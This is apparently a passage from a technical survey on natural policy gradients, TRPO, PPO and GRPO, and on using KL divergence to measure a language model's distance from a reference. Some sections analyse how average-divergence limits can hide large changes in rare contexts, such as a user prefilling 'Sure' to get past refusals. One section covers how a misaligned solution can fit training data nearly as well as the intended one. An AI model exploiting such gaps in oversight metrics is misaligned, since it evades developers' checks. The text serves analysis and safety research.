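A step like this does more damage in reinforcement learning than in ordinary training, where the next batch comes from the same dataset and later steps can usually correct the mistake. A policy gathers its own data, so if it stops taking a good action, later batches contain no evidence that the action was good. Huo, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Approximation of Inverse Fisher for Natural Policy Gradients*, give this as a reason large steps are especially dangerous in reinforcement learning.

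### A two-action example

Suppose there is one state with two actions, and the better action has a reward Δ higher than the other. The policy chooses the better action with probability p, and its parameter is the log-odds of that action. The expected reward is a constant plus pΔ, so the plain gradient is p(1 − p)Δ, which is 0.0099Δ at p = 0.01. The Fisher matrix is p(1 − p), so the natural gradient is Δ whatever p is.

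With Δ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the natural gradient takes 46 steps to raise p from 0.01 to 0.5, while the plain gradient takes about 1,080. Starting from 0.001, they take 70 and about 10,100 steps, respectively.

These figures assume exact gradients. At p = 0.01, a batch of 100 sampled actions has a 37% chance of not including the better action, and no preconditioner can supply the missing information.

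### The natural policy gradient

Kakade (2001), in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, applied Amari's method to policies. Each state has its own Fisher matrix, and Kakade averages these matrices, weighting each by how often the policy visits that state. The states that define distance therefore change as the policy changes.

Kakade also proved that the natural gradient is exactly the vector of weights in the best linear prediction of actions' advantages from their scores. An action's advantage is how much more reward it brings than the policy's average in that state. To first order, a natural-gradient step of size α multiplies each action's probability by 1 + αf, where f is the action's predicted advantage. If the logits are linear in the parameters, a long enough natural-gradient step puts all the probability on the action with the highest prediction, while a long plain-gradient step may put it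 on an action that is only better than average.

One of Kakade's experiments has two states. According to Huo and colleagues, who reuse the problem, staying gives a reward of 1 in one state and 2 in the other, and switching gives nothing. The policy starts out spending 80% of its time in the lower-reward state. The plain gradient weights each state by how often the policy visits it, so the policy learns to stay in the lower-reward state faster than in the higher-reward one, and visits the higher-reward state even less. The share of time spent in the higher-reward state fell from 0.2 to 10⁻⁷ before the policy recovered. The natural gradient cancels the weighting and reached the best policy about 10 million times sooner. Kakade used exact gradients, but a learner relying on samples would almost never see the higher-reward state again.

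In Tetris, the plain gradient did very poorly and the natural gradient did drastically better. In a smaller version of the game, the plain gradient eventually caught up.

The natural gradient should give the same results whatever units the parameters are in, but Kakade's results changed somewhat with the units. Kakade attributes this to the weighting by states, but changing the units doesn't affect which states a policy visits. The more likely cause is the damping of about 0.001 that Kakade added to F.

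### Trust region policy optimization

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO; Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) keeps the natural-gradient direction but sets the length of each step with a KL limit.

The reward of a new policy depends on the states it will visit, which nobody knows without running it. TRPO therefore maximizes a surrogate objective, which uses the old policy's data:

E[ r A ], with r = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s).

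Here A is the advantage of action a in state s under the old policy, and the ratio r corrects for the new policy taking that action more or less often than the old one. The surrogate still uses the states the old policy visited, so it matches the true performance only to first order.

Schulman and colleagues proved a limit on the error. Let η be the expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead discounted by γᵗ. Then

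η(new) ≥ η(old) + E[ r A ]/(1 − γ) − C D, with C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest absolute advantage and D is the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one in the state where it is largest. One proof runs both policies with the same random numbers, so that they choose different actions with probability at most α, the largest total variation between them in any state. The surrogate accounts for the first disagreement, so the error comes from runs with two or more. That makes it proportional to α², which is at most D.

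The right-hand side equals η(old) when the policy doesn't change. A new policy that maximizes it therefore can't be worse than the old one, a result called the monotonic-improvement guarantee.

The guarantee allows only tiny steps. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is 39,600, so a divergence of 0.01 nats costs 396. The surrogate term can be at most about 14 at that divergence. TRPO uses a limit δ on the divergence instead of the penalty, and sets δ to 0.01 in every experiment:

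1. Run the current policy, record its states and actions, and estimate the advantages.
2. Compute the gradient g of the surrogate.
3. Solve Fx = g approximately with conjugate gradients.
4. Set the step to βx with β = √(2δ / xᵀFx), the length at which the quadratic estimate of the divergence equals δ.
5. Shorten the step until the surrogate improves and the measured divergence is within δ.

Ten conjugate-gradient iterations were enough, and computing F on a tenth of the data meant the solve took about as much computation as the gradient. Without the line search in step 5, the algorithm occasionally took steps that ruined the policy.

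The practical algorithm loses the guarantee because it takes far longer steps than the bound justifies, treats the estimated advantages as exact, and limits the average divergence over states instead of the largest. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* tested a version that limits the largest divergence, but it was feasible only for balancing a pole on a cart, where it learned slightly more slowly than the practical algorithm. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later showed that limiting the average still bounds the worst-case drop in performance, though it doesn't rule out a drop.

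A limit on the average divergence also allows large changes in rare states. If a state makes up 1% of the data and the policy stays the same in all other states, a limit of 0.01 nats allows a divergence of 1 nat in that state, which is enough to lower an action's probability from 0.99 to 0.35. For language models, *QUATRO* (2026) limits the divergence for each prompt, and *TROLL* (2025) limits it for each token.

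In simulated robotics, TRPO trained policies of up to 8,206 parameters to swim, hop and walk. The natural gradient with a fixed multiplier, tuned by trying several values, failed to produce policies that could hop or walk forward. Both methods update in the same direction, so the difference must come from how they control step length. TRPO beat earlier methods on only some Atari games.

TRPO averages F over all possible actions in each state, and an estimate from sampled actions worked about as well. Schulman and colleagues call that estimate "empirical", but the actions are sampled from the policy itself, so it estimates the true Fisher matrix, unlike the empirical Fisher described earlier.

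### Proximal policy optimization and GRPO

The conjugate-gradient solve keeps TRPO expensive for large policies, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the solve with a change to the objective. Their method, PPO, maximizes

E[ min( r A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ) ],

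where ε is now a setting, usually 0.2, and clip moves r to the nearest end of the interval if it falls outside. If an action has a positive advantage, raising its ratio above 1.2 no longer improves the objective. If the ratio has moved the wrong way, the minimum keeps the gradient that pulls it back.

Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82 on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1. The best KL penalty averaged 0.74, and using no limit averaged −0.39. Some limit was clearly necessary on these tasks, but the experiment didn't include TRPO's hard limit.

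GRPO, from the 2024 DeepSeekMath project, keeps the clipping but drops the critic, a second network that PPO trains to help estimate advantages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that GRPO instead compares several responses to the same prompt. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses are correct, and correct responses earn 1 and incorrect ones 0, the correct ones get an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58.

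Clipping only loosely limits how far the policy moves. If every action's ratio r stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, the total variation in each state could not exceed 0.1 and the KL divergence could not exceed 0.0204 nats. But *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes how clipping only switches off the gradient from a sample whose ratio has gone too far, so other samples can still push that ratio further. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, note that clipping also checks only the sampled token. Total variation is half the average of |r − 1| over all tokens, so clipping relies on an estimate from a single sample.

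That estimate is poor for tokens with very high or very low probabilities. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100, far outside the limit, but the KL divergence is only about 0.009 nats. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, within the limit, but the KL divergence is 0.18 nats.

Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Euclidean Clipping*, use the Fisher metric to correct this. Their method, RIPO, replaces the fixed ε with √(δ/p), where p is the token's old probability, so rare tokens get a wider range. They describe the result as equal distance for every token, but they count only the sampled token's own term in the divergence. The other tokens must lose whatever probability it gains. The table includes that loss by treating all other tokens as one outcome, with δ = 0.02 for RIPO:

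| Old probability | Highest under clipping at 0.2 | KL divergence (nats) | Highest under RIPO | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.176 | 0.926 | 0.083 |
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.024 | 0.005 |

RIPO narrows the gap between the two tokens from a factor of nearly 1,000 to about 15.

After training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, Cai and colleagues measured an average score of 38.5 for RIPO on seven competition benchmarks, against 28.5 for GRPO and 35.3 for the best rival. RIPO also had the highest average on the other three models they tried. They ran the rivals at default settings, whereas RIPO's default δ was the best of several values tested on one of the benchmarks. Nearby values of δ also beat GRPO easily.

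Qi and colleagues replace the ratio test with a direct estimate of the divergence at each token, such as the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. They tested it on 1,460 mathematics problems that the initial model could already solve, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Methods without a limit collapsed even at very small learning rates, while theirs reached nearly perfect scores. The collapse was caused by at most 0.5% of updates, which cut the probability of a token in a poorly rewarded response by more than 0.5. Blocking only these updates stabilized training.

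They also adapted the monotonic-improvement bound to language models. For responses of T tokens with rewards of at most 1, the penalty is 2T(T − 1) times the squared total variation between the old and new policies, measured in the context where they differ most. With 1,000 tokens, keeping the penalty below 0.1 requires a total variation below about 0.0002 in every context. Practical limits are hundreds of times looser, so the theory doesn't guarantee that any particular update improves the model, though it explains why a limit is useful.

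### Do language models train with natural-gradient steps?

Reinforcement learning methods for language models generally don't take natural-gradient steps. The clipped objective has the same gradient as the unclipped one at the start of an update, so clipping affects how far the policy moves but not its initial direction. AdamW then turns that gradient into a step, as it did in all of Cai and colleagues' main experiments. *ENIGMA* (Seneque, Ho and colleagues, 2025) describes TRPO and PPO as approximate natural-gradient methods, but it also relies on ratio clipping to control the steps of its one-billion-parameter model. There doesn't seem to be a direct test of natural-gradient steps against AdamW in reinforcement learning for language models.

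A diagonal natural-gradient step would probably look quite different from an ordinary gradient step, because it divides each gradient entry by the corresponding Fisher entry and so shifts movement towards parameters with smaller Fisher entries. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (2026) reports that, before training, the 1% of parameters with the largest diagonal Fisher entries include 47% of those with the largest gradients, against 1% by chance. Some overlap is unavoidable because each gradient entry is an average of score times advantage, so its size can't exceed the square root of the Fisher entry times the root-mean-square advantage.

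Huo and colleagues estimate F⁻¹g for control tasks with little computation by replacing F with λI plus the outer product of a single vector, which is easy to invert. In their main experiments, that vector is s̄, the average score over 1,000 actions, and the resulting step is (g − c s̄)/λ, where c is a number. Since g is the average of the score s times the advantage A, the step equals the average of s(A − c), divided by λ. This is an ordinary policy gradient with a constant subtracted from every advantage, a standard way to reduce noise, so although the method did best on five of nine tasks, that result is hardly evidence for Fisher geometry.

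The comparison with conjugate gradients is more informative, because that method solves for the actual natural gradient. It scored −190 on Pendulum and 1,766 on Half Cheetah, while plain gradient steps scored −2,116 and −1,672. On Humanoid it scored lower than plain gradient steps, 3,175 against 4,539, and its results varied much more between runs.

### How small steps add up

All these methods measure distance from a recent policy, usually the one that gathered the latest batch, rather than from the policy that training began with. After the update, the new policy gathers data and becomes the reference for the next limit.

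Suppose an action has probability 0.99 in some state, and each update can change the policy there by at most 0.01 nats. Twenty updates can bring that probability below 0.01. The divergence from the original policy is then more than 4.5 nats, over 450 times the limit on each update. TRPO's experiments used 200 updates for robotics and 500 for Atari.

How quickly the total divergence grows depends on the directions of the updates. If they are unrelated, their divergences roughly add, so ten updates of 0.01 nats give about 0.1 nats. If they all point the same way, their lengths add, and because divergence grows with the square of length, the same ten updates give about 1 nat. A reward that consistently favours one behaviour pushes updates in a consistent direction.

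A large total change is the purpose of training a robot that starts with a random policy. But a language model that already behaves acceptably can lose behaviour the developer wanted to keep if its policy changes that much, even when every update stays within its limit. Preventing this requires a separate penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model. Cai and colleagues removed that penalty from every method in their comparison.

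## What to compare when measuring how far a system's beliefs are from a reference

A penalty for moving away from a fixed reference needs a measure of distance. Researchers usually state the distance in a form such as "the model is within 0.01 nats of the reference". This doesn't specify which probabilities count as the system's beliefs, what the reference is, which contexts to average over, or which distribution comes first in the KL divergence. For the same two models, the choice of contexts alone can change the result a thousandfold.

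### Next-token probabilities as beliefs

A language model's next-token distribution is the easiest thing to compare, because the model computes it in every context and the probabilities always add up to 1. But it predicts text, so facts about the world affect it only through what people write. Pretraining minimizes the KL divergence from the distribution of the training text to the model's distribution, so a perfectly pretrained model would reproduce how often writers use each word in a given context. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) cites evidence that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention the colour of a yellow one. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) warns that measurements based on these probabilities give "the probability assigned to tokens given context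 and nothing more".

The text also comes from many writers who disagree. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) treats a corpus as the work of speakers with different beliefs. Its prior is the probability that a contributor to the corpus holds a given set of beliefs, so an opinion gains weight when its holders contribute more text.

Further training a model to answer questions changes what its output probabilities should be. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model that always predicts "heads" is right 60% of the time, while one that predicts "heads" 60% of the time is right only 52% of the time. Training for correct answers therefore pushes the probability of "heads" towards 1. If it reaches 0.99, the KL divergence from the coin's distribution to the model's answers is 1.18 nats, even if the model would state the odds correctly when asked.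 Wagner and Abend argue that many reported cases of overconfidence come from this mismatch, and that the sound way to get a model's probability for an event is to ask the model to state it.

Wagner and Abend's argument is about what each kind of probability should equal, and stated probabilities can still be worse in practice. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which token probabilities were more accurate than stated probabilities on health questions, especially for smaller models. Wagner and Abend concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, but they cite a comparison in which stated probabilities did better.

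### Stated probabilities and the logarithmic score

When the answers to a set of questions are known, the logarithmic scoring rule can test both kinds of probability. A forecaster who gave probability q(x) to the outcome x that occurred receives a loss of −log q(x). If the true probabilities are p, the average loss is

−Σ p(x) log q(x) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q),

where H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) is the entropy of the true distribution. The forecaster can't change the entropy, so the loss is smallest when q equals p, and the cost of stating anything else is exactly the KL divergence from the truth. For an event with a true probability of 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.611 nats and stating 0.9 gives 0.765. The difference, 0.154 nats, is the KL divergence. Pretraining uses the same rule with tokens as the outcomes, which is why it ties the next-token distribution to text.

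Comparing two forecasters on the same questions doesn't require knowing p, because the entropy cancels when one average log loss is subtracted from the other. Stating 0.6 for the 70% event gives an expected loss 0.132 nats per question lower than stating 0.9, and a long enough record of outcomes will show this difference. Measuring either forecaster's distance from the truth is harder because it requires knowing the entropy. An average loss of 0.611 fits a perfect forecaster of 70% events, but it also fits one that states 0.555 for events that happen 90% of the time, which is 0.286 nats from the truth.

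Other scoring rules imply other distances. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), and stating q when the true probability is p raises its expected value by (p − q)². This increase is 0.01 for both of the yes/no moves in the first section's table, from 0.50 to 0.60 and from 0.01 to 0.11, although the KL divergence of the second is four times that of the first.

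Stated probabilities may not form a distribution. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) collected probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes from agents built from several language-model components. For the winning party in New York's 2026 election for governor, the three numbers were 0.83, 0.26 and 0.24, which add up to more than 1.3. Another set added up to 0.71. KL divergence applies only after such numbers are adjusted to add up to 1, and its value depends on the adjustment. Dividing the New York numbers by their total gives 0.62, 0.20 and 0.18, while subtracting the excess equally gives 0.72, 0.15 and 0.13. The divergence from the first result to the second is 0.022 nats, a little more than the divergence from 0.50 to 0.60 for a binary event.

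A system can also be coherent without knowing anything. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) points out that a system could pass all of the paper's tests of the probability axioms by always assigning 1/3 to each of three labels and 2/3 to each label's complement.

A system's stated probability may also differ from the belief that guides its actions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a test for this. If the stated probability captures the system's whole belief, then once that probability is known, the system's action should add no information about the true outcome. Suppose a model states a 0.3 probability of illness for each patient in a large group, but recommends testing more often for those who turn out to be ill. Its recommendations then depend on information that the stated probability leaves out.

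Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 16 prompts about each case, asking for probabilities, bets and decisions, and fitted a single hidden number per case to predict all the responses. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the game Werewolf (in which players deduce who has a secret role) and the results of social science experiments. For the best models, one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other responses combined. For weak models it was much less predictive, and those models also acted differently when the same decision appeared as a bet. A stated probability is therefore a reasonable measure of belief for a capable model, at least on yes/no questions.

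### Probabilities read from activations

Researchers can also train classifiers, called probes, to read a belief from a model's internal activations. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) does this for agents that have to find a key and open a door. The probes take 8,640 activations from three neighbouring tokens and predict the agent's position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. Multiplying the probabilities from the three predictions gives a distribution over complete states of the task.

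Multiplying the probes' predictions discards any correlation between the variables. Suppose the activations encode a probability of 1/2 that the agent has the key and the door is open, and 1/2 that neither is true. The product gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4, which is 0.69 nats from the encoded belief. A probe also shows what a classifier can extract from the activations, which the model may not use when it acts.

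A model's distance from a reference can depend on whether it is measured using the model's stated estimates or its predictions. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) gave language models evidence about a coin-like process and compared their stated estimates of the rate with their predictions of the next outcomes. In models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, listing past outcomes changed the predictions but hardly changed the estimates. Summarizing the same outcomes as counts did change the estimates.

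### Choosing the reference

For events with known outcomes, the natural reference is the true frequency, and we can use the logarithmic score to compare how close forecasters are to it without knowing that frequency. Questions of conduct, such as when to refuse a request, have no true frequency to use as a reference.

An ideal Bayesian reasoner can serve as the reference when one can write down a model of the evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* uses one because coin-like processes have an exact solution. But that solution depends on the prior. After three heads in three tosses, a uniform prior gives a probability of 0.80 for another head, while the Jeffreys prior, which spreads probability evenly along the Fisher–Rao distance, gives 0.875. These two ideal reasoners are 0.022 nats apart, so "within 0.01 nats of an ideal Bayesian" is ambiguous unless it specifies the prior. After 48 heads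 in 64 tosses, they are 0.00004 nats apart.

If the reference is human judgement, someone has to choose whose judgement to use. Wagner and Abend discuss a population, based on a survey of American adults, in which 80% think the Earth is round, 10% think it is flat and 10% aren't sure. A model that always answers "round" has a KL divergence of 0.22 nats to this population, and the divergence in the other direction is infinite. They also object to benchmarks that treat the share of annotators who choose a label as the probability that the label is correct. A panel of experts would be a better reference for many questions, but someone still has to pick the experts.

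An approved earlier model is usually the most convenient reference because it gives a full distribution in every context, but its errors become part of the reference.

### Contexts and direction

By the chain rule, the KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole responses is the sum of the next-token divergences along a response, averaged over responses sampled from the first model in the formula. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over a 500-token response, so a limit on divergence has to be stated as either per token or per response.

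A small average can hide a large difference in a rare context, as it could for rare states in policy updates. Suppose two models each begin 0.1% of their replies to a dangerous request with "Sure" and differ only in how often they refuse after that word. The reference then refuses with probability 0.99, and the new model with probability 0.01. The KL divergence from the new model to the reference is 4.5 nats after "Sure", but only 0.0045 nats per reply on average. If users can write the first word of the reply themselves, they can create that context every time, so the relevant figure is 4.5 nats.

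The context also includes any reasoning the model has already written. Smolin and Wilder sampled several pieces of reasoning about each case from two models, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A measured distance therefore depends on the model's reasoning so far as well as the model itself, and comparing two systems before they reason may give a different result from comparing them afterwards.

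The direction of the KL divergence determines which departures from the reference count most. KL(model ‖ reference), often called the reverse KL, is large when the model does things the reference almost never does. KL(reference ‖ model), the forward KL, is large when the model stops doing things the reference often does. In the example below, the reference chooses between two good answers and very rarely gives a harmful one.

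| | Good answer A | Good answer B | Harmful answer | KL(model ‖ reference) | KL(reference ‖ model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.001 | – | – |
| Model that almost never gives B | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.68 | 2.75 |
| Model that often gives the harmful answer | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.88 | 0.22 |

The two directions of KL divergence rank the models in opposite orders. KL(model ‖ reference) is better for detecting new harmful behaviour, but KL(reference ‖ model) may be more sensitive when checking that a model still refuses what it used to refuse.

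Training results don't settle which direction of the KL divergence to use. In *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Na, Na and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model with different penalties and asked GPT-4 to compare the outputs. On summarization, the model trained with the reverse KL beat the starting model in 85% of comparisons, while the one trained with the forward KL did so in 32%. On dialogue, the reverse KL model beat the starting model in 83% of comparisons and the forward KL model in 81%, but the forward KL model won 56% of direct comparisons between the two. They attribute the forward KL's poor summarization result to probability ratios that can explode and destabilize training, which doesn't show whether either direction measures the right thing.

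### Errors of equal size and unequal harm

Suppose the reference answers a question correctly with probability 0.90, makes a harmless error with probability 0.05 and makes a harmful error with probability 0.05. If a model raises the probability of either error to 0.10 and lowers that of the correct answer to 0.85, the KL divergence from the reference to the model is 0.0168 nats in both cases. Other f-divergences and the Fisher–Rao distance also fail to distinguish the two cases, because none of these measures changes when the outcomes are relabeled.

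The divergence from a model to the reference can even be smaller for the worse model. It is 0.051 nats for a model that never makes the harmful error and instead gives the correct answer 95% of the time, but only 0.021 nats for a model that makes the harmful error twice as often as the reference.

An argument for KL divergence is that a small value limits every kind of harm at once, including kinds nobody has thought of. By Pinsker's inequality, no outcome's probability can differ between the two distributions by more than √(KL/2). At 0.0168 nats the limit is 0.092, and the actual change was 0.05. This guarantee is useful for common errors but weak for rare disasters. As the clipping example showed, an outcome's probability can rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 with a KL divergence of about 0.009 nats.

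Weighting the contexts by importance only partly solves the problem. If 1% of contexts concern doses of medicine and each counts 100 times as much as any other context, they get about half of the total weight. But the harmful and harmless errors may be answers to the same question, and a weight on the question affects both equally. One can instead merge the answers into "harmful" and "not harmful" before computing the divergence. Doubling the probability of the harmful error then gives a divergence of 0.0167 nats, while doubling that of the harmless error gives zero.

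Another remedy is to set a separate reference and limit for each skill. The references could be recorded outcomes for forecasts, clinical guidelines for doses and an approved model for refusals. Separate limits keep a large departure in one area from being hidden by the average. People then have to sort the contexts and decide what counts as harm, because a divergence can't determine either.

### Fisher against Wasserstein

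Another objection is that KL divergence ignores how close two answers are in meaning. Na and colleagues give the example of a picture of a small cat, where the reference answer is "cat", one model answers "kitten" and another answers "table". If neither model's distribution overlaps with the reference distribution, both models are equally far from the reference under KL divergence and the Fisher–Rao distance.

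The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the lowest total cost of turning one into the other by moving probability between outcomes. It requires choosing a cost c(y, y′) for moving one unit of probability from outcome y to outcome y′. With a cost of 0.1 from "cat" to "kitten" and 1 from "cat" to "table", the two models are at distances of 0.1 and 1. The costs can also represent harm. In the earlier example, a cost of 0.1 for a harmless error and 1 for a harmful one would put the two changes at distances of 0.005 and 0.05.

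Wasserstein distance lacks the invariance that singles out the Fisher metric. It depends on the chosen transport costs, and Chentsov's theorem doesn't determine which costs are right. *Self-organized robustness in mean-field interacting systems* (Blumenthal and Reddy, 2026) shows how far the two geometries can diverge in a physical model inspired by populations of cells. The model has one matrix for how similar nearby distributions of cell states are and another for the cost of moving the population between them. Two small disturbances can leave the population at the same KL divergence from the target distribution but differ in how slow and costly they are to undo.

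Na and colleagues tested a Wasserstein penalty for language models that measures how far apart two tokens are by the distance between their embeddings, the vectors that represent them inside the reference model. They kept the computation manageable by using only each token's 512 nearest neighbours and the 128 most probable tokens, so a training step took 2.5% longer than with a KL penalty. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's outputs to the reverse-KL model's in 61% of comparisons on summarization and 62% on dialogue. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the figure for summarization was 53%.

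These results measure output quality and don't show that the embedding distance tracks differences people care about. Words with opposite meanings often have similar embeddings because they appear in similar contexts, so replacing "increase the dose" with "reduce the dose" might add only a small penalty. During training, the Wasserstein and KL penalties had a correlation of 0.92, so they were usually large for the same outputs.

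Merging outputs with the same meaning is simpler when there are few possible answers. If the reference answers "yes" with probability 0.8, "yeah" with 0.1 and "no" with 0.1, and the model swaps the first two probabilities, the KL divergence is 1.46 nats. It drops to zero once "yes" and "yeah" count as one answer. Wagner and Abend note that this is hard to extend to free text, where it isn't clear which event an answer like "probably heads" belongs to.

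### Equal outputs from different networks

Two networks can also give the same outputs on every sampled context and behave differently elsewhere. For example, one network might memorize a table of sums while another learns to add. Their KL divergence is zero on the sums in the table, but they will disagree on new ones. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that this makes ordinary testing not enough to assure safety, because a simple but misaligned solution may fit the training data almost as well as the intended one.

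They support this with a result from singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian inference in models such as neural networks. Suppose the simple solution has a loss that is higher by Δℓ nats per example, and the intended solution is more complex by Δλ on a measure called the local learning coefficient. With n training examples, the Bayesian posterior favours the simple solution as long as

n / log n < Δλ / Δℓ,

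ignoring smaller terms. The loss here is the logarithmic one, so Δℓ is also the difference between the two solutions' KL divergences from the data. If Δℓ is 0.001 and Δλ is 50, the simple solution wins until there are about 670,000 examples. If Δℓ is zero, it always wins. A gap of 0.001 nats can therefore separate two quite different solutions.

Gradient descent differs from Bayesian inference, and the evidence that it follows the same pattern comes mainly from small models. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also consider the objections that trial and error may be enough to align future systems, and that the relation between data and internal structure may be too complicated to understand. They answer with historical analogies, such as how thermodynamics helped make steam engines safe. These analogies are suggestive but don't show that we can understand how data relates to internal structure.

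Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, review a theorem that two models with identical predictions in every possible context must have the same final-layer representations up to an invertible linear map. The theorem requires the representations to be varied enough, a condition that large vocabularies easily satisfy. Near-agreement gives no such guarantee. They built pairs of models whose KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats as the predictions became more confident, while a measure of the dissimilarity of their representations stayed above 0.999 on a scale where 0 means equivalent. The two models in each pair ranked very unlikely answers differently, which hardly affects KL divergence. Their experiment on trained image classifiers is weaker evidence. Two runs with nearly equal losses arranged the classes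 differently inside the network, but the KL divergence between them was about 1.1 nats, so their predictions weren't close.

Two systems that make the same prediction can diverge when something changes, such as the evidence in the context. Suppose both give a coin a 0.50 chance of heads, one as if it had seen 64 tosses and the other as if it had seen 13. The KL divergence between their predictions is zero. After ten more heads in a row, they give about 0.57 and 0.72, and the divergence is 0.05 nats. *Same Answer, Different Future* found a similar difference in weight when one model received the same evidence in two forms. In models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, a summary of 64 observations carried up to five times as much weight as the full list. The difference nearly vanished when the model first wrote out the counts, though its answer then followed the written counts even when they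 were wrong. A better comparison would therefore measure the divergence again after giving both systems further evidence.

A more direct response is to penalize internal changes. Seneque and colleagues penalize the transport cost between the hidden states of the model in training and those of a frozen reference, to catch shifts that are small in KL divergence but large in the model's representations. They used this penalty instead of a KL penalty because combining the two made training less stable. Their model gained 12 points on a truthfulness benchmark, but the method also changed several other things, so the gain isn't evidence for the transport penalty in particular.

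### Defining alignment as closeness

Park (2026) develops an account of alignment as closeness in *Behavioural feasible set*, which studies companies that buy AI systems to help with decisions. Park represents the vendor's alignment training as a limit κ on KL(p ‖ p₀), where p₀ is the system's distribution over recommendations under neutral framing and p is its distribution after the company changes the prompt. The limit may differ between contexts.

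The account gives exact thresholds. If the system recommends option B with probability p₀ and the company has good reason to prefer option A, the prompt has to bring the probability of B below one half. That requires a limit of at least

½ log [ 1 / (4p₀(1 − p₀)) ],

which is 0.51 nats when p₀ is 0.90, 1.61 when it is 0.99 and 2.76 when it is 0.999. The limit that prevents harmful recommendations also blocks legitimate ones, since both use up the same allowance. In Park's experiments with 20 yes/no business decisions, a version of Meta's Llama after alignment training was much less able to change its recommendation than the version before it. Leading commercial models were about as rigid or more so.

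Park uses the KL limit κ as a diagnostic and doesn't claim that vendors impose one. People outside the vendor can't observe κ, so they have to infer it from the system's behaviour. To test the account, they would have to estimate κ from some prompts and check whether the KL divergence on other prompts exceeds it.

Any measure of how far a model's beliefs are from a reference penalizes the model for becoming more accurate than the reference. Suppose the true probability of an event is 0.95 and the reference gives 0.80. A model that learns the true probability moves 0.094 nats away from the reference. A model that gets worse and gives 0.61 is about as far from the reference, but 0.32 nats from the truth. With a limit of 0.01 nats from the reference, the closest the model can get to the true probability is 0.854. In general, the model can't reach the true probability if the limit is smaller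 than KL(truth ‖ reference).

Replacing the reference whenever a better one appears would fix this, but the distance from the original can then grow without limit, as it does over many policy updates. It seems better to score factual beliefs against outcomes and use closeness to an approved model only to judge conduct. Beliefs and conduct can't be fully separated, because a model that learns that a drug is more dangerous than its reference predicts should also change which requests it refuses.

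The word "divergence" can mislead here, because some alignment work aims for a large one. *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (Haldar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that several common training losses estimate how different preferred responses are from dispreferred ones. For example, the minimum loss for a method called KTO is 1 minus the total variation between the two sets. That number describes the training data, not how far the model is from a trusted reference.

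Other proposals use the geometry as a metaphor. Seneque and colleagues describe written principles as directions on a model's "information manifold", but they say their language of product manifolds is for intuition and their method doesn't follow a formal geodesic. Blumenthal and Reddy's model is complete for the population it describes, since it specifies a target distribution, a KL penalty for deviating from it and a law for how the population moves. Applying it to an AI system as more than an analogy would require a target distribution over the system's beliefs and a law for how those beliefs change.

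## Estimating the divergence between two language models

Nobody can compute the KL divergence between two language models exactly, because the sum in its definition runs over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²³⁵ responses of 50 tokens. Researchers estimate the divergence from samples instead. To estimate KL(model ‖ reference):

1. Choose prompts that represent the situations of interest.
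2. Sample one or more responses to each prompt from the model.
3. Add up the log-probabilities of each response's tokens, once under the model and once under the reference.
4. Subtract the reference's total from the model's, and average the differences over responses and prompts.

Someone who has only the reference's responses can estimate KL(reference ‖ model) instead, with the ranking differences described earlier.

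### Nats per token and nats per response

The probability of a response is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the log-ratio between two models is a sum with one term per token. By the chain rule described earlier, a divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 1,000-token response.

At a divergence of 0.01 nats per token, it takes about 300 tokens to reach odds of 20 to 1 on which model wrote a text, so a single 1,000-token response is usually enough to tell. By Pinsker's inequality, limiting the divergence to 0.01 nats per response keeps the probability of any behaviour from changing by more than about 0.07. The same limit per token allows 10 nats over a 1,000-token response, which is too large for the inequality to give a useful bound.

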